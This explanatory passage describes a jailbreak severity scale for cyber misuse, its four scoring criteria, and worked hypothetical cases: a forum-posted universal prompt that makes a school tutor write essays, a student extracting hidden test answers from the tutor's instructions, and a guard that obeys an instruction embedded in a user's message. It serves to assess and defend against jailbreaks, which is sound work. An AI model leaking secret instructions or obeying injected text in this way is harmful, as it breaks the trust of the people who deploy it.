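Part of the trouble was that companies and governments had no common way to grade a jailbreak. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version after Fable's return. This Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is several times more serious than the one below.

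The level depends on four criteria. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has, including other AI models. Breadth is the number of tasks or targets on which the method works. Ease of weaponization is how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn a known method into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get the method. A method that is already public gets the full score, and one that a trusted tester keeps secret gets zero.

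The scorer adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated informational, regardless of the other three criteria.

The scale is for cyberattacks, but two invented cases at the tutor's school show how it works. In the first, a student finds a sentence that makes the tutor write a finished essay on any subject at the first attempt, and posts the sentence on a forum. In the second, a teacher has put the answers to Friday's history test into the tutor's instructions so that it can avoid revealing them. A student extracts the answers with a method that takes dozens of careful attempts and works only on that test, and he tells only the teacher.

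| Criterion | The essays | The test answers |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because free chatbots will write the same essays | High, because the answers are available nowhere else |
| Breadth | Not scored (would be high) | Zero |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored (would be high) | Low |
| Discoverability | Not scored (would be top) | Zero |
| Level | 0, informational | Above 0, but well short of critical |

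The first student has found a universal jailbreak, but it still gets the lowest level, which makes sense if the scale is meant to measure new danger in the world. The tutor's developer would consider it more serious, because he promised the school that his product would not write essays. A company that adopts the scale will still need its own measure of whether its product does what it should.

The second case scores on only two criteria, but the teacher would have to write a new test before Friday. The framework allows for this by treating the total as a minimum level, which the people scoring a jailbreak may raise, for example when a single output is serious enough to need a response by itself. If the student posted his method online, its discoverability would jump and the level might rise too, although the guard would be no weaker.

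A bypass's severity level can also fall without any change to the guard. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month would have provided a real gain in capability, assuming no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would provide no gain today because every scanner detects the flaw.

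This makes one company's score depend on other companies' guards. If a rival releases a capable model with weak safeguards, attackers can get the same help from that model, so a bypass of the stricter model scores as less serious. The score correctly measures how much that bypass adds, but companies across the industry could all lower their scores if they all let their guards weaken.

The scale would not have settled the dispute over Fable, at least not quickly, because the two sides disagreed about the score for capability gain. If Anthropic's tests of weaker models were right and covered everything the method could do, the gain was zero and the other criteria did not matter. If the method could have reached Mythos-level abilities, the score might have been near the top. With a shared scale, the two sides would at least have known which test to run, preferably with someone other than the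 model's developer doing the scoring.

The four criteria also leave out how the guard failed. If a guard follows an instruction in a student's message and releases one harmless paragraph, the capability gain is zero, just as it would be if the guard had misjudged a borderline request. The first failure should worry the developer more, because the same instruction might work on other requests. A red team should therefore report the cause of a bypass as well as its severity.

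Anthropic has said it will start deploying countermeasures immediately for the most severe class of jailbreak, and it has opened a HackerOne programme for reports about Fable. It has also changed what counts as a bypass. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, the newer model's guards allow some vulnerability discovery, so a user who gets that kind of help from Fable 5.1 has not bypassed them.
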